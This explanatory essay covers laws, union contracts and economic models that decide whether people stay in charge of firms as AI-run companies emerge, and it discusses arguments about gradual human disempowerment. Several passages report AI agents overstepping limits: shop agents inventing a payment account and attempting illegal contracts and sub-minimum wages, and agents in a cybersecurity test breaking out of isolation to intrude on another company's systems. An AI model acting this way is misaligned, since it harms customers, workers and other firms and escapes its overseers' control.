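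Under California's law, once there is evidence that a system played a part in the decision, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also sue for punitive damages and legal fees. An earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages themselves, but the final law leaves that out. Unions can agree to waive the law if their contract provides other protection from algorithmic management.

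None of this prevents an employer from replacing its staff with software. A restaurant needs a person to confirm that a waiter deserves to be fired, but not that it still needs waiters. A companion law only adds to the notices employers must already give before mass layoffs. From 2027, those notices must identify the jobs and the technology when automation is the main cause, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

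### Human directors

Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, reserves board seats for humans. Section 141 requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". The board must manage the corporation's business or direct its management, unless the corporation's charter provides otherwise.

The rest of the section requires little of a board. A board can consist of one person, who can also hold every other office in the company. Directors can act by email without a meeting, and can give consent up to 60 days before it takes effect. The law protects them when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. One person could therefore approve a set of decisions prepared by an AI system once a month.

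Directors have a legal duty to oversee their companies, and Delaware's courts have occasionally let shareholders sue boards that made no real effort to do so. A director who approves everything an AI system decides without reading it is taking a risk. That risk gives a careful director a reason to keep good records of what the system did, but not necessarily a reason to make the decisions instead. A majority of shareholders can usually replace a director who refuses to approve the system's decisions.

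The rule costs an AI-run company about one director's pay, which hardly affects its cost per unit once it has many customers. In some cases the company may avoid even that cost by forming a Delaware limited liability company, a simpler legal form that doesn't need a board.

### A contract that limits automation

Workers can also get such limits by bargaining. The International Longshoremen's Association represents dockworkers in ports from Maine to Texas. After a three-day strike in October 2024, it negotiated a six-year contract with the United States Maritime Alliance, which represents the shipping lines and terminal operators. Article XI of their *Master Contract* forbids fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers off ships.

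The cranes that stack containers in the yard have looser rules. Employees may operate new ones remotely, but each must have at least one operator while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. The operator must control the cargo's movement, though software may assist. The contract's staffing rule is clearer than most requirements that a human make a decision, because an auditor can count operators more easily than a regulator can judge whether a doctor really considered a file.

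An employer that wants to introduce new technology has to notify the union before buying it. The two sides then have 120 days to agree locally on staffing, and a joint committee has another 30 days to settle any remaining disagreements. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within 30 days, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days after the hearings end. Even without extensions, this process can delay a disputed crane by seven months plus the time the hearings take.

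A terminal that violates these rules pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. At $54 an hour, the top basic wage since October 2026, that would pay about 32 full-time dockworkers. A terminal that could replace many more than 32 workers might prefer to pay, but the union may refuse to work there if the operator won't acknowledge the violation, and a strike would cost the terminal far more.

The union and the employers announced that the agreement "protects current ILA jobs" and allows technology that will create more, according to the ILA's *International Longshoremen’s Association and United States Maritime Alliance Officially Sign Historic Six-Year* (2025). During the dispute, port operators had argued that American ports were falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). But those ports can't unload a ship bound for Savannah, so they put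 less pressure on American terminals than Brazilian ore put on the Great Lakes mines. Like the mines before the 1980s, American ports have customers who can't easily go elsewhere, and the union takes part of the benefit as jobs. The limits on automation will be open to bargaining again when the contract expires on September 30, 2030.

### Arguments for and against the laws

Supporters of human-decision laws mostly argue that a mistaken machine can harm someone who can't argue with it. Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote California's firing law, called AI systems "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments" and wants AI to remain a tool that humans control, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026). Becker similarly argued about health insurance that an algorithm can't fully understand a patient's history. In Illinois, the head of the department that licenses therapists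 contrasted "real, qualified professionals" with programs that assemble answers from all over the internet, Digital Health Insights reports.

The safety arguments for these laws depend on how often software makes mistakes, and would weaken if it came to make fewer than people do. The accountability argument would not weaken, because a patient may still want to know who refused the treatment and be able to take that person to court. But that argument requires that the person had a real chance to decide otherwise. If a doctor has 1.2 seconds to decide, holding the doctor responsible mostly protects the insurer that set the pace.

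Licences can also help buyers trust sellers. George Akerlof argued in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that when buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones, they won't pay enough to keep the good sellers in business. He mentioned the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers as one remedy. If clients couldn't tell a safe AI therapist from a dangerous one, a ban on AI therapists might protect the market for therapy as well as the clients.

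Milton Friedman answered arguments of this kind in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He thought governments could certify competent practitioners without forbidding anyone else to practise, so buyers would know who was certified and still be free to choose. In his view, licences mostly serve the people who already hold them. In Illinois, his approach would mean labelling approved therapy chatbots instead of banning all of them.

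Opponents also point to the cost. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed Cigna's system, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and would add "administrative expense to medicine". He said the system had saved billions of dollars and that everyone gains when insurers don't pay for unneeded care. Newsom vetoed a broader version of the firing law in 2025 because it imposed notice requirements "on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill would make it harder and more expensive for small businesses to use independent contractors (Law360, *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*). The version Newsom signed in 2026 leaves out contractors and covers firing and discipline but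 not hiring or promotion.

Illinois does not allow a chatbot to provide therapy without a therapist, which may leave people who can't afford a therapist with no treatment. Researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial in 2025 in which 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used a therapy chatbot called Therabot or went on a waiting list. Among those with depression who used it, symptoms fell by about half on average, a larger improvement than on the waiting list. But the researchers had built the chatbot for therapy and monitored its conversations so that they could step in. The trial is therefore better evidence for allowing supervised AI therapy than for allowing unsupervised use of any chatbot.

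## Firms run by AI agents and the argument that they would displace human-run ones

Laws like these would make little difference if human decisions were also the cheapest and best. Some AI researchers expect that they won't be, and that competition will push out organizations that keep people in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make this argument in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar argument in evolutionary terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), claiming that competition among companies and among armies favours AI systems that take over human roles.

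### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems become cheaper and better than people at nearly all mental work, including decisions about investment, prices and suppliers.
2. Organizations that hand these decisions to AI gain an advantage over those that don't.
3. The others have to do the same, or they lose customers and investors until they fail.
4. People lose influence over the economy, although no AI system set out to take it from them.

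Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people eventually moved to work that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may leave much less of that work. A person has to decide which figures a calculator adds, but an AI system can increasingly make that decision too.

Proponents of this argument give several reasons why firms would profit from delegating to AI. AI systems may come to make business decisions faster than managers, and a firm that has people check each decision would lose much of that speed. A firm can add copies of an AI system as fast as it can buy computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, while few equivalent requirements apply to AI. This legal advantage would exist even if AI were no better at the work.

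The claim that AI-run firms would use their advantage to displace human-run ones relies on Alchian's selection argument, which is stronger when the cost gap is larger and buyers respond to it more readily. The gap may also widen before AI is ready to take over the work. If people expect AI to replace a profession, fewer of them will train for it and firms will spend less on training, so human-run organizations will have fewer good people to hire.

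Human-run firms could be displaced without closing. A wholesaler that lets an AI system choose its stock, prices and suppliers may keep its name, owners and warehouse staff, but people no longer make its main operating decisions. The Great Lakes mines survived by giving up their work rules, and many human-run organizations might survive by handing such decisions to AI, a change that would not show up in bankruptcy figures.

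AI-run firms could displace human-run ones without any AI system wanting that outcome, just as none of Alchian's travellers had to know which road had gasoline. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could still be a permanent loss of human influence. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's work.

### Why automated firms might have an edge

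In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, imagines a company in which AI systems do every job, including management. He thinks people pay too much attention to how intelligent each system will be and too little to what a company could do with many copies of it.

A company with one outstanding engineer can't hire a thousand more like her, but it could run a thousand copies of an equally good AI system. It could also copy a team of AI systems that had worked well together. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive. A human chief executive learns about the company mostly from summaries, but the central AI system could absorb what all its copies had learned from customers and projects. Google might then find it worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for that one role.

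Copying might also make market selection stronger. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Patel quotes, argues that the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, who can't be copied. In India's well-managed textile firms, managers ran out of time to supervise more plants. A firm that could copy its managers would not have this limit, so a cost advantage would turn into growth faster. In the model of market shares, that means a higher *k*.

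Patel says he is only 25 percent sure that such firms will work roughly this way. He also doubts that one firm must take over the whole economy, because a company needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are any good. Shareholders might find it harder to control a chief executive who knows far more than they do. And copies of one system may all make the same mistakes, as happened in one of the first businesses run by AI agents.

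### Shops run by AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to answer questions and take actions, such as ordering goods. In early 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, helped set up the shop and sent people to restock the fridge. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers on the office messaging system.

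The shop lost money. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts, then started offering them again within days.

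Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most useful changes, and says it had rediscovered why companies have bureaucracy.

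Claudius also got a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It used the same underlying model as Claudius and, unsurprisingly, had many of the same weaknesses. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other goods to order, did better, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate.

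People still had to keep the agents out of legal trouble. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It was also vulnerable to customers who tried to trick it. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), an AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock.

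Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the office experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. One of them, Andon Market, is a gift shop in San Francisco that opened in April. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed candidates and hired the staff. It also chooses the products, sets prices and plans shifts.

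Early visitors to a San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna found empty front windows, no price tags and far too many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months, which its founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After about five months the shop had taken in roughly $20,000, and its budget had shrunk to just over $60,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

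The shop probably lost more than the $40,000 missing from its budget. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI model (about $20,000) together exceeded revenue by about $37,500. That would leave only about $2,500 of the missing money for stock and two people's wages, so Andon Labs probably pays some costs separately.

Revenue of $20,000 is about $130 a day. Luna had estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. That estimate looks too low, because $500 a day is $15,000 a month, which would leave $3,500 for stock and wages after rent and the AI model.

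Luna was also a lenient and forgetful boss. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. Lukas Petersson, a founder, likes how kind Luna is to the staff, but says more ruthless models made higher profits in tests. An agent that earns more for shareholders might therefore treat workers worse.

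One shop is weak evidence about AI-run businesses in general. Many new human-run shops lose money in their first months, and nobody gave a person the same budget and lease for comparison. Andon Labs also opened the shop to learn where agents fail, and plans to replace the model whenever a better one appears.

### Competence and coordination

Running an organization takes more than being good at its separate tasks. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), economists and AI researchers at Google DeepMind, built an economic model that separates competence from coordination. Competence determines how much a firm of a given size produces per worker, and coordination determines how well output per worker holds up as the firm grows. The researchers stress that their results are scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, not forecasts.

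Their main example has 14 workers. Six coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers have the reverse. Two coordinators have a skill of only 1 at both but are better at helping others work together. Every firm needs both kinds of work, so its competence is

competence = 2 / (1 / average coding skill + 1 / average writing skill)

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, because poor writing holds the work back. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. If *m* is the number of workers, then

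output per worker = competence × e^(1.75*m* / (1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(coordination − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the burden of dealing with more colleagues. Coordination here is the firm's average, with 0.75 for a coder or writer and 0.97 for a coordinator. Output per worker is highest at

best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

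For a team of coders and writers, this is 1.75 / 0.25 − 1, or 6 people. The formula does not include competence, so raising workers' skill makes a firm more productive but not larger.

| Firm | Competence | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| One coder | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Six coders | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Three coders and three writers | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Three coders, three writers and a coordinator | 4.4 | 13.0 |
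| Seven copies of an AI system with a skill of 3 at both tasks | 3.0 | 8.8 |

The coordinator lowers output per worker but raises the firm's total from 83 to 91. The last row shows the formula applied to a hypothetical AI system with the average person's coordination, 0.78. In a test of individuals, this system would beat all 14 people, none of whom has a competence above 1.8. Yet the team of seven people produces about 50% more than seven copies of the system.

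That team can undercut the AI firm as long as a person costs less than about 1.5 times as much as a copy. If computing becomes cheaper, the most the team can afford to pay its members falls in proportion. Human-run firms could then keep their customers for a while if their members accepted lower pay, as handloom weavers did.

### Large markets, small markets and sudden displacement

At a coordination of 0.90 the best size is 16 or 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1 there is no best size, because every extra copy makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues doubt that people can get above 1, since human attention is limited and workers have their own careers. Copies of one AI system might, because they can pass on everything they know and pursue the same goal.

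The 14 workers can sell in a large market, which buys any amount at the same price, or in a small one, which buys at most 200 units. The results depend on what AI is good at:

| AI system | Large market | Small market | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the average person | Human and AI firms | AI firms | All have jobs, but coders' and writers' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 |
| Beats everyone at both tasks | AI firms with human coordinators | Teams of coders and writers | Coordinators earn 0.48, coders and writers 0.39 |
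| Coordination above 1, ordinary task skills | One giant AI firm | Human firms and mixed firms | Some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Beats everyone at everything, with coordination above 1 | One giant AI firm | Coders and writers work alongside AI firms | Coordinators lose their jobs |

In this model, a small market protects a human-run firm much as distance protects an inefficient concrete plant. An AI firm whose advantage comes from size can't use it where customers want only 200 units. In the last row, people also survive because they are cheap compared with computing. Imas and colleagues note that this scenario describes AI that has only just reached that level, and they do not consider what happens if it improves further.

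The speed of displacement depends on whether people and AI work in the same firms. In one scenario, a mixed firm gradually replaces its coders and writers as AI becomes more skilled. In another, human teams compete with separate AI firms, and a copy of the AI system costs the same as the lowest wage people will accept. The AI system has a skill of 4 at both tasks, and its coordination rises from 0.80. All 12 coders and writers keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when a copy produces about 13.7 units, compared with 13.8 for a person in a balanced team. Just above that level, AI firms are cheaper, and all 12 people lose their jobs at once.

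The sudden loss of jobs happens well before coordination reaches 1, so it does not require a giant AI firm. Workers would see some warning in their pay. By the model's formulas, people in the human teams could earn about 13 percent more than a copy costs when AI coordination was 0.80, and this premium would shrink to zero by 0.85.

The drop is sharp partly because buyers in this model switch as soon as a rival is slightly cheaper. In the model of market shares, the human teams would decline more slowly. When AI coordination is 0.90, the cost gap is about 13 percent, and with *k* = 1 the ratio of the human teams' share to the AI firms' share would halve every five and a half years.

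A giant firm may also emerge more slowly than the large-market result suggests. With a coordination parameter of 1.01, growing from 1,000 copies to a million raises output per copy by only about 7 percent. Imas and colleagues also expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to hinder its growth.

Current AI systems seem to be far below the threshold of 1. One estimate cited by Imas and colleagues puts coordination in teams of agents between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents multiplies output by only 1.4 to 1.6. They add that the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner.

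Imas and colleagues also mention an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents set up a message board during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They count this as a failure of coordination because the agents did not simply do their assigned tasks. But it also suggests that hundreds of agents can work together, and that getting them to work on what a firm wants may be the harder problem.

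### The layoff trap

Firms might also automate more than is good for them as a group. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, start from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving in wages, but the worker's lost spending falls on all the firms in the market. Automation also gets harder as it goes on, because a firm replaces the easiest jobs first. In their model, a firm chooses

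share of jobs automated = (saving per job − lost sales per job / number of firms) / friction

Friction here is the rate at which the cost of automating another job rises. If the firms could act as one, they would count all the lost sales and choose

jointly best share = (saving per job − lost sales per job) / friction

Suppose each firm has 1,000 workers who earn $50,000, and AI can do the same job for $15,000, saving $35,000 per job. A displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income from a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the remaining $35,000 on these firms' products, so the firms lose $17,500 in sales per automated job. The cost of automating another job rises from nothing for the easiest job to $50,000 for the hardest.

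| Number of firms | Share of jobs each firm automates | Change in each firm's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +$3.1 million |
| 2 | 52.5% | +$2.3 million |
| 7 | 65% | +$0.8 million |
| Very many | 70% | none |

A monopolist automates least because it bears all the lost sales. With very many firms, each one automates twice as many jobs as would be best for the group, and the whole gain in profit disappears. If automating were equally easy for every job and saved only $10,000 each, seven firms would each automate everything and lose money on every job they replaced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by automating whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

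The firms can foresee all of this, but a voluntary agreement to hold back would not last because any of them would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that neither a tax on profits nor a basic income for everyone would change how much firms automate. Retraining and giving workers shares in the firm would narrow the gap, but only a tax on each automated job would close it. With seven firms in this example, the tax would be $15,000.

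The size of the problem depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half their income on these firms' products, which might be true of a large part of the economy but not of one industry. If workers spent 2 percent, lost sales would be $700 per job, and the firms would jointly choose to automate 68.6 percent of jobs, close to the 70 percent they would choose separately. The rest of the lost spending would hurt firms in other industries, which have even less influence over the decision.

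No firm fails in this model, and people may still run all of them. It supports the displacement argument on a narrower point, that managers may be unable to stop competition from pushing them toward an outcome they dislike. It also suggests that protection from competitors can preserve jobs as well as inefficiency.

### What firms have done so far

Most of the evidence so far concerns human-run firms that use AI, not AI-run ones. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of those jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite this as a sign that firms are already in the race they describe, though a chief executive may prefer that explanation to admitting that the company had overhired.

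According to studies collected by Imas and colleagues, startups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than other startups of the same age and have fewer layers of management. Established firms that adopt AI seem to move people out of routine jobs without shrinking overall. Chatbots have hardly changed total earnings or hours, although most of that evidence predates AI agents. Employment of junior workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 7.7 to 19 percent, mainly because firms hired fewer of them, while senior workers' jobs and pay have held up.

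AI has caused the most disruption in online freelancing, where people sell their work individually. After AI tools arrived, freelancing sites had fewer jobs, freelancers earned less, and the remaining jobs were more complex. This fits the model, in which a coder produces 3.6 units alone and 13.8 in a balanced team. Freelancers have no colleagues to make up for the skills they lack, so an AI system can undercut them long before it can undercut a good team.

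## Whether the same protections would hold against AI-run competitors

Online freelancers have little to protect them from cheaper AI systems, but some of organizations' protections have lasted for decades against ordinary competitors. The model of market shares suggests how these protections might fare against much cheaper rivals. If buyers' responsiveness *k* is 1 and the cost gap is 5 percent, a weak firm's share relative to its rival's halves every 14 years. A protection that makes buyers a tenth as responsive stretches this to about 140 years. If AI-run rivals then widen the gap to 50 percent, the share halves every 14 years again, as it would for an unprotected firm facing an ordinary rival.

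### How large the gap might be

Nobody knows how large the cost gap will be, partly because firms differ in how much of their cost AI could remove. Suppose a manufacturer spends $100 per unit, of which $15 goes to people who plan, buy, sell and keep accounts. If AI did their work equally well for $1, an AI-run rival's cost would be $86, and the gap would be 15 percent of the average of the two costs. A software company might spend $80 of every $100 on such people. If AI also did their work for $1, its rival's cost would be $21 and the gap would be 131 percent. With *k* = 1, the halving time is 4.6 years for the manufacturer and about six months for the software company.

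An AI system that also bought materials more cheaply would widen the gap further. A system that made bad decisions, like the agent that filled its San Francisco shop with candles, could reverse the gap. The gap also depends on the price of computing, which could rise if many firms want to automate at once.

Driverless taxis are among the few AI services that already compete with people on price, although people still manage the companies. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives San Francisco fares from late November 2025 to January 1, 2026, collected by the price-comparison app Obi. A ride averaged $19.69 with Waymo, $17.47 with Uber, $15.47 with Lyft and $8.17 with Tesla. Measured the same way as a cost gap, Uber was 12 percent cheaper than Waymo and 73 percent more expensive than Tesla.

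Fares are a poor guide to costs, though. Tesla still paid safety monitors to ride along and was probably subsidizing its rides, while Waymo could charge extra because some riders liked driverless cars. Waymo's premium over Uber has shrunk to 13 percent, from 31 percent in an earlier Obi study described by Automotive World.

### The protections compared

The table covers the protections from the earlier cases and adds buyers' preference for human service, which matters only against AI.

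| Protection | Depends on | What ended or weakened it | Open to an AI-run firm? | Keeps people in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from rivals | Buyers, transport costs | Cheaper foreign ore | Yes, if it opens nearby | No |
| Established customers | Buyers | Newcomers slowly found customers | Yes, in time or by buying the firm | No |
| Subsidies, rescues and soft loans | A government or bank | Bankruptcy law, closures, sales | Yes, if its closure would do enough damage | Only if the funder insists |
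| Size limits and reserved products | A legislature | Repeal | Yes, if it owns little machinery | No |
| An agency's political allies | Politicians | A change of party | Yes | No |
| Workers and towns that resist closure | People who would lose by it | Money ran out | Hardly, if it has few workers | Sometimes, if workers own the firm |
| Owners who accept low returns | The owners | Better alternatives | Yes, if its owners are patient | Yes, if they want to run it themselves |
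| Low pay | People who work there | Better jobs, faster machines | No, but cheaper computing has the same effect | Only while people make the decisions |
| Licences | A legislature | Services outside the legal definition | Only through a licensed person | In the licensed work |
| Human-decision mandates | A legislature and inspectors | Approval in seconds | Yes, by paying someone to approve | Only if that person can refuse |
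| Union limits on automation | A union that can strike | In force until 2030 | Only on the same terms | No, but people stay at the machines |
| Preference for human service | Buyers | Weak in several recent tests | Partly, by hiring people to serve | In the work customers see |

Most of these protections don't depend on who runs the organization. An AI-run concrete plant in a remote town would be as safe from distant rivals as a human-run one. An AI-run company that supplied most of a country's hospitals might be as hard to close as a large bank.

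An AI-run firm has a harder time getting support from people who would lose if it closed, because it has fewer workers. In the invented example of a factory with 1,000 workers, keeping it open was worth $10 million a year to the workers, their town and the suppliers. With only 50 workers, that would fall to $2.4 million, and few people would come to a meeting to save it. A human-run firm that replaces its workers with AI also loses these defenders, so it depends more on its customers.

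### Who makes the decisions

A protection that keeps an organization open may not keep people in charge of it. The plant in the sparse town, for example, makes concrete for $40 a yard and earns about $43,000 a year. Distance keeps rivals away, but the owner could still gain by handing decisions to an AI system. If the system handled prices, orders and deliveries and cut the cost to $36 a yard, the plant would earn more than $150,000 a year, provided its rivals' costs stayed the same.

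Protection makes replacing human managers with AI less urgent. The Great Lakes mines kept their wasteful rules until foreign ore threatened them, and a sheltered firm may keep its human managers because nothing forces it to replace them. But Robe River's new owners abolished restrictive practices when the mine was in no danger. A sheltered firm may likewise get a new owner who wants the savings from AI.

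To keep people in charge, a protection has to make their decisions worth paying for or make it illegal to do without them. Mandates for human decisions take the legal route, and the amount of human work they require is a rough sign of whether they succeed. If compliance takes almost no time, as when a doctor spends 1.2 seconds on each claim, the software is probably making the decisions.

People might also stay in charge because buyers want someone to answer for the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as AI makes the work cheap, a person can guarantee the result by staking their reputation on it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that the law, not the market, maintains a minimum demand for accountable people. Either way, a person could guarantee the work without directing it, so this demand may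 not keep people in charge.

Owners who like running their businesses are a more reliable protection for human control. The 58-year-old shopkeeper who stays open for $18,000 a year does so partly for the independence, and he would lose some of it if he let software choose his stock. But this protection depends on him, and whoever buys the shop may only want the income.

A funder could make human direction a condition of its support. The American government replaced General Motors' chief executive before it financed the company's bankruptcy, and a government could also require that people approve a rescued firm's investments. Unions could bargain for human direction too. The Great Lakes miners took part of their mines' surplus in the form of jobs, and workers elsewhere could accept a say in decisions as part of their share. As at the mines, though, this would be possible only while there was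 a surplus to divide.

### Whether buyers prefer human service

Buyers might pay more for human service even without any law. In the share model, this premium is subtracted from the gap, whereas distance lowers *k* and so slows a firm's decline at any gap. If buyers will pay 10 percent more for a human-run firm's service, the firm loses no share at a gap of 10 percent. At a gap of 20 percent, the premium doubles the halving time from 3.5 years to 6.9, but at a gap of 50 percent the halving time rises only from 1.4 years to 1.7.

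In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested for such a premium with real money. Participants designed simple computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions and trying out each version. An AI system designed other games by giving the same agent one set of instructions, without trying the result. Participants then said how much they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of the plain game it was based on. They offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for other participants' games.

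Games by professionals such as game developers and graphic designers also did worse than the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed each game made no clear difference. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know and 6.0 cents more when they did. The same coding agent built every game, so the experiment compared human direction with AI direction, and buyers preferred AI direction.

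The designers had expected the opposite. Before they saw the AI's idea, amateurs predicted that its game would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Managers who are as confident as these designers may count on a premium that buyers won't pay. But the result may not extend to barbers or therapists, whose customers know them, and Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that we can learn much from it about star musicians or authors.

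People express a stronger preference for human work when they aren't paying for it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), readers rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers chose between hypothetical hiring systems, and human involvement mattered more to them than any feature of the procedure.

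In Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel's field experiment with 70,000 real applicants for customer service jobs, however, 78 percent of those offered a choice picked an AI interviewer over a human one, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Applicants may have been comfortable with this partly because people still made the hiring decisions, as Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* explains. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found that replacing an agency photograph with a matched AI image hardly changed demand for a newsletter among 2,870 British adults, whether or not the image was labelled.

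The preference for human service may be stronger at the expensive end of a market. *Human Is Gold* (Tatavarthy, Martuza and Thorbjørnsen, 2026) found that airline and bank customers with gold or platinum status reacted worse to chatbots than basic customers did, even when the chatbot solved the problem equally well. In a Medallia survey reported by CX Dive, more than two thirds of consumers said they expect human service to become a premium feature.

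In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas argues that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will have more to spend on things whose value depends on the person who provides them, such as teaching, care and craftwork. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints, and making a print exclusive raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent but AI-generated art by only 21 percent. He also points to Starbucks, which reversed some of its automation and hired more baristas after concluding that customers valued hospitality.

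Imas supports his forecast partly with what rich households buy today. In a comment on the essay, a reader named Philip objected that this is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once incomes are much higher. He argued that nobody could have looked at the spending of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England and predicted how an American on $40,000 spends money today.

Even if Imas is right, the demand he describes is for people customers can see. A coffee chain could keep its baristas while an AI system set shifts and prices, much as the agent running the San Francisco shop already employs people to serve customers. Customers may also change their minds with experience. *Human or Robot?* (2025) found that each earlier robot delivery made a customer 0.07 to 0.19 percent more likely to choose a robot again. Human deliveries were similarly habit-forming, so preferences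 may depend heavily on which service customers get used to.

### Governments that want AI-run companies

A government that bars AI-run firms can't stop other governments from inviting them. In 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create the "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would operate and which could have no human shareholders. President Javier Milei offered AI companies light regulation and low taxes, saying "We are open for business", according to Futurism. His minister Federico Sturzenegger said that Europe would risk losing AI production if it did not change its company law too, according to osna.fm's *Argentina Plans Legal Framework for Humanless AI Companies*.

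Argentina's bill on AI-run companies would still require a human to answer for a company's debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). BusinessDay, which compares the plan with Delaware's success in attracting company registrations, reports that the bill would recognize the company as a legal person but would not give the AI system that status.

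The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI executive cannot be imprisoned, so nothing would deter it from ruining a company or firing people unjustly. Milei's office replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that Harari had praised limited liability as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions. But the companies Harari praised had human directors whom a court could punish for fraud.

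Other governments may copy Argentina to avoid losing companies, even if they don't think it is right. Suppose ten countries each host 50 companies that pay $1 million a year in tax, and all ten require human directors. If one country drops the rule and attracts 20 companies from each of the others, it gains $180 million a year and the others lose $20 million each. Once all ten have dropped the rule, each is back to 50 companies, but none requires human directors. In practice, few companies would move just to avoid paying one director, so this competition is more likely to weaken expensive rules, such as a requirement to review each decision carefully.

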